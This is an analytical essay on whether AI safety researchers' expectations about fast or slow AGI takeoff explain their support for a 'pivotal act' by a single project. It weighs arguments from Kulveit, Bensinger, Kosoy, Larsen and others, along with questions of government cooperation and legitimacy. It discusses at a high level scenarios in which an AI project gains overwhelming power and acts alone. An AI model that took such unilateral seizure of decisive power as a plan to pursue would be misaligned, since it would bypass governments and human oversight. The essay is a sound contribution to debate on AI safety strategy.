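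### Do beliefs about takeoff and pivotal acts have a common source?

People's views on takeoff and pivotal acts might be correlated even if neither affects the other. Kulveit suspected that people start with a deep intuition about whether intelligent systems change smoothly or sharply, and that this intuition guides their search for arguments, so they mostly find ones that support it. He added that this doesn't make those arguments wrong.

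Kulveit pointed out that people with views like MIRI's expect sharp change in several places. They expect AGI to differ fundamentally from earlier AI, they expect individual systems to make sudden jumps in ability, and they place most of their hope in a sudden rescue. He thought these beliefs occurred together more often than they would if people had reached each one independently.

A common source could produce a strong correlation by itself. Suppose 50 people have an intuition that change is sharp and 50 that it is smooth. In the sharp group, each person has an 80 percent chance of expecting a fast takeoff and, independently, an 80 percent chance of supporting a pivotal act. In the smooth group, both chances are 20 percent. On average, 68 percent of the people who expect a fast takeoff will support a pivotal act, compared with 32 percent of those who expect a slow one. Yet persuading someone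 that takeoff will be slow wouldn't change their view of pivotal acts.

Bensinger answered that his belief in a fast takeoff came from particular facts about intelligence. A machine that can multiply two-digit and four-digit numbers can probably multiply three-digit ones too, because it would be harder to build one that couldn't. Similarly, he thought it would be easier to build an AI that excels at physics and could learn chemistry well than one that excels at physics but could never learn chemistry. Both sciences involve forming hypotheses, choosing experiments and noticing when something doesn't fit, and people can do both without special brain machinery for either.

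From this he concluded that AGI, as an invention, will at some point go from not working to working, and that general intelligence is powerful because it is useful almost everywhere. If both are true, AGI will be a sudden and enormous danger, and somebody will have to act fast. He therefore thought his views about AGI were enough to explain the need for a pivotal act. He denied having any general faith in sudden change, just as someone can doubt that everything is a sphere without having any special faith in other shapes.

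Kulveit wasn't satisfied. He thought nobody can reason reliably about kinds of AI that don't exist yet, so intuition strongly affects which arguments seem convincing. Bensinger might sincerely find the overlap between physics and chemistry decisive because he already found sharp change plausible. But Kulveit could likewise be convinced by arguments for smooth change because he already found that plausible.

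According to Bensinger, Christiano thinks that AGI may in effect already exist and only need improving. If Bensinger came to agree, his own reasoning implies that he should see less need for a pivotal act, but if Kulveit is right, Bensinger might well go on supporting one for other reasons. Christiano and Kokotajlo have moved toward expecting a faster takeoff without coming out in favour of a pivotal act. Kulveit's account predicts this if their forecasts changed and their intuitions didn't, but it also fits the legitimacy objection and pessimism about alignment.

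Kosoy's review offers further evidence that these beliefs tend to go together. She describes two loose camps, which she calls "Prosers" and "Poets". Prosers tend to be more optimistic than Poets, expect a slower takeoff and learn by experimenting on existing AI, whereas Poets tend to prefer solving problems in theory before they appear. Comparing the camps can't show which of their differences explains their views on pivotal acts. People who hold only some of a camp's beliefs are more informative. Kosoy considers herself a Poet and finds a fairly fast takeoff plausible, but she is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and dislikes the term "pivotal act".

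### What else do people mean by "slow takeoff"?

Even if someone says they lost interest in pivotal acts because they came to expect a slow takeoff, the speed itself may not be the reason. In 2026 Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project criticized the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff because people easily attach unstated assumptions to them. They may take "slow takeoff" to mean that the public and governments will recognize the danger, or that alignment will be much easier. Either assumption would weaken the case for a pivotal act, but either could be false even if takeoff is slow.

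Larsen thought Christiano's economic test was arbitrary. He preferred to ask when AI would automate coding, then all AI research, then nearly the whole economy, and how far apart these milestones would be. One commenter replied that this would replace a real disagreement with shallow forecasting. The commenter agreed that "fast" and "slow" are bad names, but thought the question of smooth or sharp change had been one of the main disagreements in AI safety for about ten years.

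Larsen's milestones help show whether people stopped supporting pivotal acts because their takeoff forecasts changed. Suppose someone expects a year between the automation of AI research and superintelligence, and supports a pivotal act because they think governments usually take three years to reach an agreement. If they later expect a gap of five years and drop the plan, the new forecast probably changed their mind. If they still expect one year but drop the plan after deciding that governments could agree in six months, they changed their mind because of their view of governments. Someone who says only that takeoff now seems "slower" could be describing either change.

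Views of government may have changed for reasons that don't depend on how fast AI improves. One EA Forum commenter on Critch's post suspected that opposition to regulation came partly from the libertarian background of some of the field's founders, and wondered whether governments were less slow and incompetent than people in the field assumed. Krakovna was somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation a year after her survey, because AI governance had made progress and more people had acknowledged the risks.

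But the speed of takeoff can affect how convincing the legitimacy objection is. If one company goes from ordinary AI to overwhelming AI in a week, telling it to leave the problem to governments may amount to telling it to do nothing. If the same change takes five years, governments have time to act, and the company has a much weaker excuse for acting without them. So someone might sincerely object that the company has no right to act alone, and might have reached that view because they came to expect a slower takeoff. Cooperation could sometimes be easier if AGI came sooner, though. One respondent in the DeepMind survey thought that cooperation among Western AI laboratories might be enough to end the danger or gain time, especially if AGI came soon.

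What people want to do about AI can also influence what they say about takeoff. The LessWrong commenter who later became more optimistic about alignment had argued that AI companies would never accept a story about sudden takeoff and pivotal acts, but might listen to one in which dozens of organizations make critical decisions during a gradual takeoff and all of them need to get safety right. The commenter acknowledged that a story isn't true just because it persuades people, and thought a gradual takeoff was more likely anyway. Still, someone who wants to work with AI companies has a reason to emphasize gradual change regardless of the evidence for it.

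A gradual takeoff might lead people to abandon pivotal acts even if it didn't make the world safer. One LessWrong commenter found Christiano's picture potentially more frightening than Yudkowsky's, because the world could change in surprising ways while a project prepared to act, leaving it with a plan that no longer worked. Another commenter expected discontinuous progress but didn't think Yudkowsky's argument depended on it. If AI becomes dangerous before it becomes able to stop other projects, smooth progress doesn't help and may make matters worse. Someone who abandoned pivotal acts only because progress looked smooth would not have considered which of these comes first.
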